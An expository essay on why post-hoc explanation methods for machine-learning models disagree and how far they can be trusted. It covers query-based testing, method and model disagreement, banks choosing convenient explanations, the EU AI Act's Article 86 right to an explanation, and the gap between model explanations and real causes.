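Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then testing it by running the model. Suppose we want to know whether the output changes by at least 0.01 anywhere within 0.05 of the current feature value, in one direction, and we know the slope never exceeds 1. If the output changes that much at some point, it must also differ from its original value everywhere within about 0.01 of that point. This stretch is 0.02 wide, so a random query has a 40% chance of landing in it and detecting the change. Five queries detect it with probability $1 - 0.6^5$, or about 92%. If the point is at the edge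 of the range, only half of the stretch lies inside the range, and we need 11 queries to reach 90%.

The number of queries the method needs grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 queries for a detection rate of over 90%. Changes near the edges could again require many more, and the guarantee still holds only if a limit on the slope is known.

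A direct test can take much less work when researchers have a specific suspicion. DeGrave and colleagues needed only a few edited X-rays to show that their network responded to a particular marker. The test inputs must also be relevant to the question, and we may learn little about how the model treats real X-rays by altering pixels at random.

### When methods disagree

Engineers often run several explanation methods and hope they agree. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found disagreements. Most checked whether the methods differed on the top features, their order, or whether a feature counted for or against the prediction. All but one thought the numerical scores of different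 methods were not comparable.

Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into measures. Suppose one method's top three features are salary, open loans and age, in that order, and another's are open loans, salary and capital. The lists share two of three features, so feature agreement is 2/3. Neither shared feature has the same position in both lists, so rank agreement is 0.

One study compared six explanation methods on data about reoffending, credit, news articles and photographs. For the news articles, rank agreement among the top 11 words was mostly below 0.1. For the photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP scored large patches of the image and agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad scored single pixels, and their correlation was 0.001. Feature agreement was higher on the reoffending data, partly because the comparison used the top five of only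 seven features, so any two lists had to share at least three.

Much of the disagreement arises because the methods calculate different things. In the tabular data, the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed strongly with gradient times input, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. Han and colleagues' comparison shows that both pairs' results can be correct because they are answers to different questions.

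In practice, people rarely choose an explanation method based on the question it answers. In an online study, Krishna and colleagues showed researchers and engineers pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve the conflict.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that explanation methods agree more. It takes no side in the debate about the value of explanations and treats them as signals to use alongside other checks. This is a reasonable defence of explanations in engineering, where a misleading signal may lead only to an unnecessary test. But agreement is not evidence that the explanations are correct if the network was trained to produce it. Two methods can also agree because they share a flaw.

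### When equally good models disagree

Two models that predict equally well can have different explanations, even when the same method is used to explain both. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, tested this with six pretrained image networks that predict how authentic people find AI-generated images. They trained only a small final part of each network on ratings of 1,367 images. They repeated this ten times per network and computed explanation maps with Grad-CAM, LIME and a masking method.

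Several networks predicted the ratings well, reaching about 80% of the accuracy that the noise in human ratings allows. For most of these, the maps changed little when the researchers retrained the final part. This is limited evidence of stability, because all ten versions of each network shared the same pretrained layers. Maps from different networks usually agreed only weakly, even when the networks predicted equally well. Two VGG networks had mainly learned to judge image quality, which is correlated with perceived authenticity.

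Chen, Yu and Muttaqi (2026), in *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation*, found similar disagreement within one network design. Their classifier identifies voltage faults in a power grid. Three versions with slightly different parameters all recognised a signal that combined flicker with a temporary drop in voltage, but their maps differed on whether the flicker, the drop or both had led to the decision. The researchers propose sampling many plausible sets of parameters, computing a map for each, and reporting the range of scores.

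That range is useful for learning which parts of the signal any good classifier would use. It is not a margin of error for the map of the classifier in use, because that classifier has one set of parameters and may depend entirely on the flicker.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) states this kind of disagreement as a theorem about rankings of correlated features. In the earlier example, two models agree on all the data, although one uses only $x_1$ and the other only $x_2$. A faithful ranking must put $x_1$ first for the first model and $x_2$ first for the second, but a stable ranking must be the same for both, since they are equally good models of the data. A ranking can be both faithful and stable only if it leaves the two features tied. Whether stability across models is desirable depends on the purpose of the explanation; an applicant refused by the first model, for example, has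 no reason to want an explanation that also fits the second.

### When the explainer and the recipient want different things

So far we have assumed that whoever produces the explanation wants it to be helpful. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) distinguish this cooperative setting from an adversarial one, in which the parties have conflicting interests. An engineer debugging her own model wants the most revealing explanation she can get. A bank that has to explain a refusal may want an explanation that is hard to contest, while the applicant wants grounds to contest it.

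The results above show that such a bank can choose among several methods and baselines, and among models that predict equally well. It does not need to invent an explanation, since each one may be a correct output of a published method. Bordt and colleagues argue that it would be difficult or impossible for an outsider to detect such a choice. At best, an examiner could check that the explanation is consistent with the decision. An examiner with enough access to run the model would do better to test its decisions directly, for example by changing an applicant's sex and checking whether the decision changes.

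A regulator could remove part of this freedom by fixing the method, its settings and the reference data in advance. The bank would still choose the model, and Anders and colleagues showed that networks with nearly identical predictions can have almost any explanation map. Counterfactuals are somewhat different, because an applicant can test them. If the bank says it would have accepted her with a salary €5,000 higher, she can reapply once she earns that much. But the bank still chooses which of many possible counterfactuals to show her, and it may pick one that omits a suspicious feature.

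Bordt and colleagues conclude that if society will not grant the user of a black box this discretion, it should prohibit the black box and require an interpretable or otherwise constrained model. Such a requirement may reduce accuracy less than people have assumed. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, by Madsen, Ismail and colleagues at the company Guide Labs (2026), describes an 8-billion-parameter language model trained to make its predictions partly through concepts that people can understand. Training also hides words at random, so the model learns to handle the otherwise unfamiliar inputs that an explanation method creates when it removes features. By the company's own measurements, the model's average benchmark score is within about 10% of similar models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. The approach cannot explain a model already trained in the ordinary way.

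### What the EU AI Act requires

Bordt and colleagues found no general duty to explain individual decisions in a draft of the EU's AI Act, but Article 86 of the final Act contains a right to an explanation. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including systems that assess creditworthiness. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

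Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The Article 86 right to an explanation is in the Act's separate part on remedies, so the postponement may not cover it directly. But the right applies only if the system counts as high-risk, and it is unclear whether an applicant can rely on it before the postponed rules apply.

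Günther and colleagues doubt that current post-hoc methods could satisfy the Act. But Article 86 doesn't mention SHAP scores or any other technical method. A bank might explain the system's role by describing which data it used, what the score meant and how much weight an employee gave it. The main elements of the decision are harder to state if nobody knows what determined the score. In that case, an attribution map would need the kind of supporting evidence Günther and colleagues ask for.

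### From the model to the world

Scientists often explain a model to learn about the phenomenon it predicts. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that this inference from model to phenomenon fails even with a perfectly reliable model and a perfectly faithful explanation. A model is reliable if its predictions match what happens, and an explanation is faithful if it matches the model. Neither property establishes that the model reaches its predictions in the way that the world produces the outcomes.

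Suppose people with stable jobs are more likely both to keep pets and to repay their loans. A model could then predict repayment well from the number of pets a person has, and a faithful explanation would show that it uses that number. The explanation would not show that getting a dog makes anyone more likely to repay. A better explanation of the model would only describe in more detail how it uses the number of pets.

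Some philosophers reply that a reliable model justifies belief even if it works differently from the world. Oh and Jin accept this for predictions, so the bank may be justified in expecting a pet owner to repay. They reject it for claims about causes or mechanisms, which need other evidence, such as an experiment, an established theory, or a comparable system that researchers already understand.

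This limitation also applies to linear models that people can read directly, because their coefficients describe how the model uses correlations. In a randomised trial, a faithful account of how predictions depend on treatment may support a causal claim, but the evidence for causation comes from the randomisation.

Oh and Jin defend a more modest use of explanations, which is to suggest hypotheses for scientists to test. The maps of perceived authenticity could be used this way. If one network's map highlights the hands in an image, researchers can alter the hands and ask people to rate the image again.
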